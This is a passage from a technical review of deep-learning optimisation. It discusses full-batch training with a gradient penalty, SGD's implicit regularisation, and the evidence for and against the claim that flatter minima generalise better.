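Geiping and colleagues divide the training set into fixed blocks, the same ones they use for batch normalisation, and train on

L(w) + (η/4) · average over blocks of ‖∇L_B(w)‖²

where L_B is the average loss over block B. They never reshuffle the blocks, so the penalty involves no random sampling. Its coefficient follows the learning rate, reaching 0.2 at a peak rate of 0.8.

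Descending this loss requires the gradient of the penalty, which for one block with gradient g_B is (η/2)H_B g_B. Geiping and colleagues approximate the Hessian-vector product by a finite difference:

H_B g_B ≈ [∇L_B(w + εg_B) − ∇L_B(w)]/ε, with ε = 0.01/‖g_B‖

They move the weights a distance of 0.01 uphill on the block's own loss, compute the gradient there, subtract the original gradient and divide by ε. This takes one extra gradient calculation per block. A full run took 3 hours and 14 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 8 hours and 40 minutes using automatic differentiation. In preliminary runs, the two methods reached 94.20% and 94.34%, so the approximation does not seem to explain the improvement.

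The approximation can matter in other settings. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, trained with SGD and a penalty on the gradient. Approximating the penalty's gradient with a fairly large uphill step gave better test accuracy than computing it by automatic differentiation. The best results came from configurations close to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which takes its gradient from a point a short distance uphill.

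The finite-difference formula shows how the two methods are related. With the penalty, each block contributes

(1 − s) · ∇L_B(w) + s · ∇L_B(w + 0.01 g_B/‖g_B‖), with s = η‖g_B‖/0.02

If s = 1, this is exactly the SAM gradient for the block with a radius of 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.8, s = 1 when the block's gradient has length 0.025. Shorter gradients give more weight to the ordinary gradient, and longer ones make its weight negative. SAM on the full gradient, which averaged only 68.77% in the earlier comparison, takes one uphill step for the whole training set, so it cannot respond to differences between blocks.

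### Accuracy with the penalty

The table gives the validation accuracy of ResNet-18 after 3,000 full-batch steps with clipping.

| Penalty | Peak rate 0.4 | Peak rate 0.8 | Peak rate 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.85% | 93.75% | |
| Blocks of 128 | 94.70% | 95.54% | 95.69% |
| Blocks of 32 | 94.97% | 95.68% | 95.23% |

Of the two figures for a peak rate of 1.6, one comes from two runs and the other from a single run. At a peak rate of 0.8, both block sizes bring full-batch training to within 0.2 points of SGD's 95.70%. The training loss hardly changes, falling from 0.00173 without the penalty to 0.00158 with blocks of 32, so the penalty improves generalisation rather than fit.

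Doubling the learning rate η from 0.4 to 0.8 helps only when the penalty is used. But the penalty's coefficient is η/4, so it doubles too, and the published results do not separate the two effects. Geiping and colleagues report only that they found no better coefficient in a brief search.

The same settings worked on other networks. With blocks of 32 at a peak rate of 0.8, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 finished 0.3 to 0.4 points above SGD. VGG-16, with its higher clipping limit, finished 0.5 points below, which is within the spread of its SGD runs.

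When Geiping and colleagues added the penalty to SGD, accuracy was 95.81%, almost the same as without it. They conclude that the penalty replaces something SGD already has, rather than improving training in general. The result fits that explanation, but SGD may already have been close to the best accuracy this network can reach. The penalty may also have been weaker, since its coefficient would be only an eighth as large as in the full-batch run if it followed SGD's learning rate.

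The formula gives the SGD baseline an implicit penalty with a peak coefficient of 0.025, ignoring momentum, while the full-batch run needed an explicit coefficient of 0.2. The match between the two methods therefore shows that a penalty of this form can replace sampling, but not that it reproduces SGD's bias at its actual strength.

### The penalty on other datasets

In *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) tested the penalty on four image datasets. They trained ResNet-18 with batches of 5,120 images as a stand-in for full-batch training, and tuned the learning rate and the penalty strength.

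| Dataset | Batches of 128 | Batches of 5,120 | Batches of 5,120 with penalty on blocks of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.33% | 90.00% | 91.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.01% | 66.45% | 70.22% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 39.64% | 27.71% | 37.78% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.69% | 90.37% | 92.77% |

The penalty recovered between 72% and 85% of the lost accuracy. With blocks of 2,560 images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 64.23%, lower than without the penalty. This supports the idea that differences between small blocks matter more than the length of the overall gradient.

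These runs used random batches, so they do not extend the full-batch result to other datasets. Novack and colleagues warn against relying on CIFAR-10 alone. Giving every large-batch step the same length almost matched small-batch accuracy on CIFAR-10, but left ResNet-18 more than four points behind on CIFAR-100. Geiping and colleagues tested their full-batch method only on CIFAR-10.

### Training without random augmentation

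The full-batch runs so far still included random flips and crops. Geiping and colleagues removed this source of randomness by training either on the original images alone or on a fixed dataset with ten altered copies of each image.

| Training data | Full batch with clipping and penalty | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 89.17% | 84.32% with default settings, 90.07% with double the learning rate |
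| Ten fixed copies of each image | 95.11% | 95.20% |

On the original images, full-batch training beats SGD with default settings but trails tuned SGD by 0.9 points. The comparison with tuned SGD is fairer, although full-batch training kept the settings chosen for augmented data. On the tenfold dataset, the difference is 0.09 points, based on a single full-batch run.

After random initialisation, the only randomness left in these full-batch runs is rounding error. To check its effect, Geiping and colleagues repeated the run that used random augmentation and blocks of 32, this time in a mode that makes GPU calculations exactly repeatable. Accuracy was 95.66%, practically unchanged.

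These results show that ResNet-18 can reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without random sampling. This one counterexample is enough to refute any theory in which good generalisation always requires sampling noise, at least for this network and dataset.

Geiping and colleagues do not rule out an effect from noise. When they reshuffled the blocks every epoch, accuracy rose from 95.68% to 95.91% for ResNet-18 and from 96.06% to 96.50% for ResNet-50. They also point out that deterministic gradient descent can behave chaotically, so a statistical description of its path may still be useful.

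Full-batch training is also impractical. It makes ten times as many passes through the data as SGD and computes two gradients per block instead of one, so it does about 20 times as much work. On the tenfold dataset, the ratio is about 200.

### Lower bounds for convex problems

Theory for convex losses seems to suggest the opposite. In *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)*, Amir, Carmon and colleagues study methods that use only the full training loss and its gradient, never the gradient of a single example. They prove that for some convex problems, any such method needs at least on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to come within ε of the lowest possible loss on new data, while SGD needs only on the order of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 million steps for the full-batch method and 10,000 for SGD.

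The bound also covers momentum, adaptive step sizes, added noise that does not depend on the data, and regularisation such as weight decay. In the construction, the full gradient contains the direction toward a good solution from the first step, but accidental features of the training sample outweigh it.

The bound does not contradict the experiment, because it concerns worst-case convex problems and the loss of ResNet-18 is not convex. Amir and colleagues also point out that the method of Geiping and colleagues is not full-batch by their definition, since both the penalty and batch normalisation use information from small blocks. A penalty on the full gradient would still fall under the bound, because its finite-difference version needs only full gradients. Information about individual examples or small blocks therefore matters in both the theory and the experiment, but the experiment obtains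 it without random sampling.

The proven advantage of SGD can also disappear after the first pass through the data, as Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) show in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. With n examples and a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, one pass brings the loss on new data within about 1/√n of its minimum. In the worst case, this gap no longer shrinks as n grows once SGD makes a second pass. The SGD baseline makes 300 passes, so the one-pass guarantee could not explain its accuracy even if the loss were convex.

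### Gradient variability as a measure of sensitivity

Lan and colleagues offer a reason why differences between training examples should affect generalisation. Another training sample from the same source would have led to somewhat different weights. If the solution depends heavily on which examples happened to be in the sample, it is likely to do worse on new data. Under their assumptions, the expected generalisation gap is approximately

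½ Tr(H · V)

where H is the Hessian at the solution and V measures how far the final weights move when one training example is replaced. A solution can therefore have a small gap because the loss is flat, because the weights are insensitive to single examples, or because they move mainly in flat directions.

Retraining with every possible replacement would take far too much computation. The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, estimates this kind of sensitivity by drawing repeatedly from the sample itself. Lan and colleagues argue that the variation in mini-batch gradients similarly estimates one part of an upper bound on the gap, and that the variance part of SGD's hidden term keeps this variation small.

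Each part of the bound becomes an explicit regulariser. The first is the average squared distance between the gradients of single examples and the full gradient. The second is the squared distance between the current mini-batch gradient and the full gradient. In a small regression model with 40 training examples, the best test loss was 14% lower with both regularisers than with only the first.

For a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, they used only the second regulariser and left out the full gradient to save time. This left a penalty on the squared length of the mini-batch gradient, the same quantity that Geiping and colleagues penalise on fixed blocks. This penalty generally lowered the test loss, although strong penalties could raise it at higher learning rates.

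This improvement came on top of ordinary SGD, whereas Geiping and colleagues found almost no benefit from adding their penalty to SGD. The results do not directly conflict, because the networks, datasets and penalty strengths differ, but they make it less certain that SGD already provides all the regularisation such a penalty can offer.

Lan and colleagues say that their bootstrap argument relies on SGD's sampling noise and does not extend to GD. But they want to keep the variation between examples small, and full-batch training can also compute and penalise that variation directly. They tested their regularisers only with SGD, so it is unknown whether adding them to plain GD would steer it away from the spurious minimum in their two-weight problem.

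## Whether flatter solutions generalise better

Flatter solutions tend to generalise better when researchers vary only the batch size. The relationship often disappears or reverses when they vary the learning rate, the optimiser or the network, so low sharpness is not a reliable explanation for good accuracy. The two may still occur together because the same training choices produce both.

### The argument from large batches

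The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Large batches lead training to sharper solutions than small batches do.
- Sharper solutions generalise worse.
- Therefore sharpness causes the loss of accuracy seen with large batches.

Keskar and colleagues supported the premises with experiments on six networks. They trained each network with Adam, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. They continued every run until the loss stopped improving and averaged the results over five random starting points. Training accuracy was above 99% except for the large-batch speech network, which reached 98.35%.

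The table gives test accuracy and the box measure of sharpness, which is the largest increase in loss within a small box around the weights. The sharpness values are for the wider of the two boxes.

| Network and data | Accuracy, small batch | Accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
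| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

The large batch gave a much sharper solution and lower accuracy in every row, but a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. The large-batch solution was 167 times sharper and 0.2 points less accurate on MNIST, and 9 times sharper and 3.1 points less accurate for the shallow CIFAR-100 network. This comparison is rough because each network has its own loss surface.

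These results do not establish that flatness causes better generalisation. Changing the batch size also changes the gradient noise and the number of updates, and either could affect sharpness and accuracy separately. Keskar and colleagues also tried data augmentation and two modified training methods with large batches. These narrowed the accuracy gap, but the solutions were still relatively sharp.

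### Why a wide valley might help

The intuition is that the test loss differs slightly from the training loss. Suppose the training loss is ½aw², where a is the curvature, and the test loss is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1. A network trained to w = 0 then has a test loss of 0.005 in a wide valley with a = 1, and 0.5 in a narrow valley with a = 100.

This argument assumes that new data shift both valleys by the same distance. New data might instead tilt the loss, adding a slope of 0.1 to both valleys. The minimum then moves by 0.1/a, and the loss at w = 0 is 0.1²/(2a) above the new minimum. That is 0.005 in the wide valley and 0.00005 in the narrow one, so the narrow valley is better in this case. Lan and colleagues' formula for the expected generalisation gap, ½ Tr(H · V), covers both cases because it combines the curvature H with V, which measures how far the weights would move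 if one training example changed.

Keskar and colleagues also mention an argument from description length. Weights in a flat valley can be written with fewer digits, since rounding them barely changes the loss, and in statistical theory, models with shorter descriptions are expected to generalise better. But rescaling the weights can change how many digits they need without changing the function.

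### Lower sharpness without better accuracy

Kaur and colleagues tested whether lowering the largest Hessian eigenvalue improves accuracy. They trained VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, using batches of 100 or 5,000 images. They stopped each run at 99% training accuracy, so poor fit cannot explain the differences between runs.

With batches of 100, raising the learning rate lowered the sharpness and improved test accuracy, as the flatness argument predicts. With batches of 5,000, raising the learning rate still lowered the sharpness, which stayed close to the stability threshold, but accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain learning rate. Some small-batch and large-batch runs ended with about the same sharpness, but the small-batch runs were much more accurate. Between these batch sizes, the benefit of a high learning rate shrank gradually as the batch grew.

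SAM, which is designed to keep the loss low throughout a small ball around the weights, showed the same pattern. A larger radius lowered the sharpness at both batch sizes. It improved accuracy with batches of 100 but not with batches of 5,000, where it sometimes reduced accuracy.

| Change to training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
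| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Does not rise, sometimes falls |
| Larger batch and learning rate in proportion, small batches | Falls | Stays the same |
| Very strong dropout | Falls | Falls |
| Adding batch normalisation at a high learning rate | Stays about the same | Rises |

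The dropout result comes from a smaller network trained on Fashion-MNIST. Switching off up to 20% of its units at random helped slightly. Switching off 70% gave a flatter solution than switching off 10%, but a less accurate one.

These results show that lower sharpness is not enough to improve accuracy, even among solutions that ordinary training reaches. However, Kaur and colleagues measured only the largest eigenvalue, so average curvature might behave differently. Also, when they added batch normalisation to VGG-11, higher learning rates and SAM did improve accuracy with batches of 5,000, although the SAM result comes from a single random seed. ResNet-18 in the full-batch experiments also uses batch normalisation, so a higher learning rate could improve its accuracy even though it did not improve the plain VGG-11's.

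### Correcting for rescaling

The largest eigenvalue may be the wrong measure of flatness, since rescaling the weights can change it without changing the network's function. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this defence of flatness with adaptive sharpness, which measures changes in each weight relative to that weight's size.

They compared models with the Kendall rank correlation. This looks at every pair of models and is 1 if the sharper one always has the higher test error, −1 if it always has the lower, and near 0 if there is no relation. They examined three large collections:

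- 56 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, trained from scratch on ImageNet with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%.
- 72 versions of CLIP, a model first trained on images with captions. All but the base model had further training on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.
- 50 copies of the language model BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in their random seed.

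Adaptive sharpness did not identify the best models in any of them. For the vision transformers, the correlation was near zero or negative. For BERT, it never exceeded 0.04, even on a set of deliberately misleading sentences where the models' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

The CLIP models suggest why the relationship can reverse. On drawings and other images unlike the training photographs, flatter models did worse. They had usually been trained at higher learning rates, which lower sharpness but also raise error on these images by erasing more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset.

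The large models had not always fitted their training data, which could have distorted the measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharper models had clearly higher test errors. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 with another. For vision transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

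The ResNet result is the most relevant to full-batch training, because the network and dataset are the same. It supports using flatness as a guide to generalisation when most of the training recipe stays fixed, but much less so when comparing runs with different recipes, such as the default run and the fully modified one.

A simple model shows that no single measure of sharpness can suit every dataset. In a diagonal linear network, the output is the sum of βᵢxᵢ over the inputs xᵢ, and each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights. With a suitable correction for scale, average sharpness at a minimum equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|.

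| Coefficients | Average sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 2 | ½ |

The first solution is flatter on average, and the second is flatter in the worst direction. Low average sharpness is the better guide to generalisation if the true rule depends on a single input, while low worst-case sharpness is better if the rule depends a little on every input. Choosing the right measure therefore requires knowing something about the rule the network is supposed to learn.

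### The flattest solutions can memorise

Sharp solutions that generalise well show that flatness is not necessary for good generalisation, but the flattest solutions might still always generalise. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that whether they do depends on small details of the network.

In one test problem, each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The loss is the squared error, and sharpness means the trace of the Hessian. For a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), every flattest solution generalises once the number of training examples is somewhat larger than d.

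Adding biases to the first layer breaks this guarantee. The network can then memorise the data by giving each training example its own neuron, which responds only to that example. Such a network fits the training set exactly and outputs zero for every other input. With 30-dimensional inputs and 100 training examples, it is correct on about one in ten million possible inputs.

The memorising network can nevertheless be as flat as any network that fits the data. When the training error is zero, the trace is twice the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. Suppose one neuron responds to an example with strength s and passes it on through an output weight v, so that vs is the correct output, 1 or −1. The squared length of the gradient is then

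s² + v²(d + 1)

Since the size of vs is fixed at 1, this sum is smallest when both terms are equal, and its value is then 2√(d + 1). For d = 30, the smallest possible trace is therefore about 22.3. Both the memorising network and a four-neuron network that computes the correct product for every input reach this value. The trace doesn't distinguish them because it depends only on how the network responds at the training examples.

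Wen and colleagues also checked which solution training finds. They used SAM with one example per step, which favours a low trace.

| Two-layer network | Do all flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitably complete training sets | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation, which rescales each example's signals separately | No | Yes |

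In the network with biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than full-batch GD with weight decay but generalised much worse. With layer normalisation, SAM generalised almost perfectly even though equally flat memorising solutions existed, so something other than flatness must have led it to the solution that generalised. These networks are far smaller than an image classifier, but the results rule out any general law that predicts generalisation from sharpness alone.

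### Batch sizes, seeds and optimisers

*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) reports the most recent measurements on image classifiers, which show both why the flatness argument looks convincing and where it fails. In these CIFAR-10 experiments, the loss gap is the test cross-entropy minus the training cross-entropy.

| Network | Batch size | Largest eigenvalue | Loss gap |
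|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 94 | 0.229 |
| ResNet-20 | 8,192 | 613 | 0.399 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 128 | 9.3 | 0.180 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 8,192 | 19.0 | 0.306 |

Larger batches led to sharper solutions and wider generalisation gaps on both networks. The training losses of the Wide-ResNet runs differed by only about 12% on average, so a difference in fit is unlikely to explain the wider gaps on that network. This is good evidence that sharpness and the generalisation gap are correlated as batch size varies. It does not show that sharpness causes the wider gaps, because at an equal number of epochs the largest batch also takes far fewer steps (256 times fewer for ResNet-20).

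Balsubramani trained ResNet-20 with 20 random seeds at one batch size and found no correlation between sharpness and the loss gap. This is limited evidence against a link, because the runs had little real difference in accuracy for sharpness to predict. Their test errors had a standard deviation of 16 images out of 10,000, less than the 26 that randomly choosing the test images would produce for a single model. With only 20 runs, the study would also fail to detect a fairly strong correlation of 0.6 about one time in five.

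Flatter solutions can generalise worse when different optimisers are compared. Lion, which uses only the sign of each weight's update, produced the flattest Wide-ResNets but the largest generalisation gaps. Its average top eigenvalues were between 0.6 and 1.7, compared with 9 to 103 for Adam and SGD with momentum, and its loss gaps were 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.18 to 0.32 for the other two.

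The network's high confidence after training with Lion probably explains this. Lion reached training losses as low as 0.000006, against roughly 0.001 to 0.004 for the other optimisers. With cross-entropy, near-certainty about the training images leaves almost no curvature with respect to the network's scores. It also makes the loss from each mistake on a test image very large, which widens the loss gap. Lion's test error, which depends on the number of mistakes but not on confidence, was no higher than Adam's.

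In a separate 50-epoch experiment with ResNet-20, Balsubramani found that plain SGD reached the sharpest solution but had the smallest loss gap. Its top eigenvalue ended at about 1,000, compared with 158 to 202 with momentum added. Its test error was also higher, at 11.5% against about 9.1%. Plain SGD therefore looks like a counterexample to the flatness argument if generalisation is measured by loss gap, but it fits the argument if the measure is test error.

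The result for the Wide-ResNets also depends on how generalisation is measured. Across optimisers, all nine correlations between sharpness and the loss gap had the opposite sign to the flatness argument's prediction, but eight had the predicted sign once Lion was excluded. Eight of nine also had the predicted sign when Balsubramani used test error instead of the loss gap. None of these correlations was clearly different from zero. The data are too few to show that sharpness is a misleading guide across optimisers in general, but they do show that a single optimiser whose networks make very confident predictions can reverse the trend.

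Measuring curvature with respect to the network's outputs avoids the rescaling problem, but the network's confidence still affects the result. In another set of ResNet-20 runs, this curvature correlated with the loss gap at about 0.5 to 0.6 for a batch size of 32, and at −0.60 to −0.76 for a batch size of 8,192. The large-batch runs were still far from fitting their training data. In both groups, the curvature closely followed the training loss.

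### The dispute over delayed generalisation

In a pattern called grokking, a network gets every training example right but does poorly on new ones until much later, when its test accuracy suddenly rises. Because the delay is so long, researchers can check whether the solution becomes flatter when the network memorises the training data or when it generalises.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* that generalisation requires flatness. They trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and tracked its relative flatness. This is the curvature of one layer weighted by the size of its weights, and lower values mean flatter solutions. This measure stayed high while the network memorised and fell sharply when test accuracy began to rise.

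They then trained with an extra loss term that rewards sharpness. On CIFAR-10, this kept a ResNet-10 at about 60% validation accuracy, compared with about 78% without the term. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a vision transformer reached about 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the term partway through training, accuracy recovered. On CIFAR-10, the relative flatness value fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training.

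As a comparison, they tested neural collapse, the tendency of a network to map all images of a class to nearly the same point in its second-to-last layer. Preventing this clustering in a ResNet-18 left its accuracy unchanged. Disturbing the final layers therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, which makes the result for flatness more informative.

But the term that rewards sharpness also opposes the cross-entropy loss. Han and colleagues note that the term is effective only while the network is uncertain about its predictions. Their intervention therefore changes confidence as well as flatness, and a network that cannot become confident may learn less for that reason alone. They also acknowledge that encouraging flatter solutions brings little improvement, and that flatness helps only if the learned features represent the wider data well.

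The theory in their paper proves that neural collapse leads to low relative flatness, because the measure shrinks exponentially as the last layer's weights grow and the network's predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) points out that this proof does not connect flatness to generalisation.

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, ran the opposite intervention, using SAM to make solutions flatter. He trained one- and two-layer transformers on modular addition, using the full batch at every step. None of the 180 runs with SAM but no weight decay generalised, at any search radius. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised.

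The table gives average results for the one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with a SAM radius of 0.5.

| Training | Runs that generalised | Largest eigenvalue | Relative flatness (lower is flatter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither SAM nor weight decay | 0 of 5 | 0.0021 | 48 |
| SAM only | 0 of 5 | 0.00003 | 0.28 |
| Weight decay only | 5 of 5 | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| SAM and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 1.3 | 1,562 |

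The flattest solutions failed to generalise while the sharpest succeeded, which is strong evidence that flatness is not sufficient for grokking. The result also counts against a simple version of the claim that flatness is necessary, since the runs with both SAM and weight decay generalised despite very high values on the measure Han and colleagues use.

Harwani explains the role of weight decay with a variant of the problem from Wen and colleagues. He builds one network that memorises and one that generalises, both with the same trace. With 30 inputs, 100 training examples and the simplest choice of scale, the trace is 32, but the squared length of the weights is 87,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the generalising one. Weight decay therefore favours the generalising network, while a preference for flatness would not distinguish between the two.

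SAM sped up generalisation when weight decay was present. For the one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, the average time to generalise fell from about 11,200 epochs to about 2,800. Each SAM step needs two gradient calculations, so the total computation fell by only about half. In Harwani's two-layer model, SAM can make a memorising solution unstable where ordinary GD would stay, but only after weight decay has shrunk the weights. Seeking flatness may therefore help a network leave a bad solution without determining which solution it reaches next.

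The dispute is not fully settled. Harwani accepts that his results do not necessarily contradict those of Han and colleagues, because relative flatness can change with the network's confidence even when its predicted classes stay the same. The SAM-only runs may look so flat partly because, without weight decay, their scores can keep growing. Harwani also could not separate the effects of flatness and weight decay on image classifiers, where ordinary training generalises anyway.

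### Where theory favours flat solutions

Flatness guarantees good generalisation in some settings. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, study one with normally distributed inputs and labels that depend on only a few directions in the input. There are as many training examples as input dimensions, and a two-layer network has enough neurons to fit every example exactly.

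Their first theorem concerns solutions that predict badly because their neurons point in the wrong directions. Rescaling can make such a solution flatter, but only up to a limit. For ReLU networks with n training examples, its trace stays at least about √n times the smallest possible trace, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100. Their second theorem shows that every solution close to the minimum trace generalises if the labels contain little noise, come from a sum of functions that each depend on one direction of the input, and are easy for the network to approximate.

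This appears to conflict with the memorising networks of Wen and colleagues. Vardhan and colleagues reply that the counterexample requires every training input to be a corner of the shape that encloses them all, which they say is unlikely for normally distributed inputs. That is doubtful, because when there are as many random points as dimensions, every point is almost surely a corner, as in a triangle or a tetrahedron. A better reply is that their main theorems cover networks without biases, for which Wen and colleagues also found that flatness guarantees generalisation. Vardhan and colleagues' claim that their results extend to networks with biases is less secure.

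Their guarantee applies only to solutions that are nearly as flat as possible. It does not imply that the flatter of two ordinary solutions will generalise better, which is the comparison that matters for trained image classifiers.

Other theoretical work uses all the eigenvalues instead of a single number. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) study the whole set of weights that training keeps visiting, because training with a large learning rate may never settle at one point. They prove a bound on the worst generalisation gap within that set. The bound depends on a quantity they call the sharpness dimension, which they base on the Lyapunov dimension from the theory of chaotic systems.

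The classical Lyapunov dimension shows why the top eigenvalue is not enough. As in the stability calculation, each GD step multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector with curvature a by |1 − ηa|. The dimension measures how many directions it takes for shrinking in some of them to cancel growth in others. The table shows two cases at a learning rate of 0.1:

| Curvatures in two directions | Growth factors | Lyapunov dimension |
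|---|---|---|
| 21 and 15 | 1.1 and 0.5 | 1 + ln 1.1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.14 |
| 21 and 19 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 1 + ln 1.1 / ln (1/0.9) ≈ 1.90 |

Both cases have the same sharpness, but training explores a more complicated set in the second. A direction with zero curvature has a factor of 1 and counts fully toward the dimension, so a low dimension is not the same as ordinary flatness. The theory may explain why training at the edge of stability can generalise well, but it does not support the rule that a smaller top eigenvalue means better generalisation.

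Bounds of this kind can also be too weak to explain how a real network generalises. Balsubramani derives a bound that tightens as the Hessian's log-determinant, the sum of the logarithms of its eigenvalues, decreases. For a network with 1.47 million weights and 50,000 training images, the version with a simple data-independent starting assumption gives no information unless the curvature is almost equal in every direction. Trained networks are far from meeting that condition, because their Hessians have a few large eigenvalues and very many near zero.

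### Flatness in the repaired full-batch runs

Flatness may accompany the accuracy of Geiping and colleagues' repaired full-batch runs without causing it. Longer training and clipping improved the fit to the training images, and a better fit can by itself make a model both flatter and more accurate.

Comparing runs that fit equally well is a better test. With clipping but no penalty, doubling the peak learning rate halved the calculated stability threshold and left accuracy almost unchanged. Kaur and colleagues similarly found that a higher learning rate can lower sharpness at large batch sizes without improving accuracy. With the penalty, the same doubling raised accuracy, but it also made the penalty stronger. Nobody has measured the sharpness of these runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

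SAM's poor results on the full gradient also give little support to the flatness explanation, although Geiping and colleagues tested only one version of SAM.

The gradient penalty is the hardest case to interpret, because it improved accuracy by almost two points with hardly any change in training loss. It may work by making the solution flatter or by making the gradients of different training images more similar, and these effects are difficult to separate. For a two-class classifier, an image whose correct class has probability p adds approximately p(1 − p)‖∇h‖² to the trace of the Hessian, where ∇h is the gradient of the network's score with respect to the weights. The squared length of that image's loss gradient is (1 − p)²‖∇h‖². Both contain ‖∇h‖², so a penalty that makes the score less sensitive to the weights reduces both the average curvature and the differences between the images'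 gradients. A flatter loss slice would therefore appear whichever effect improved accuracy.
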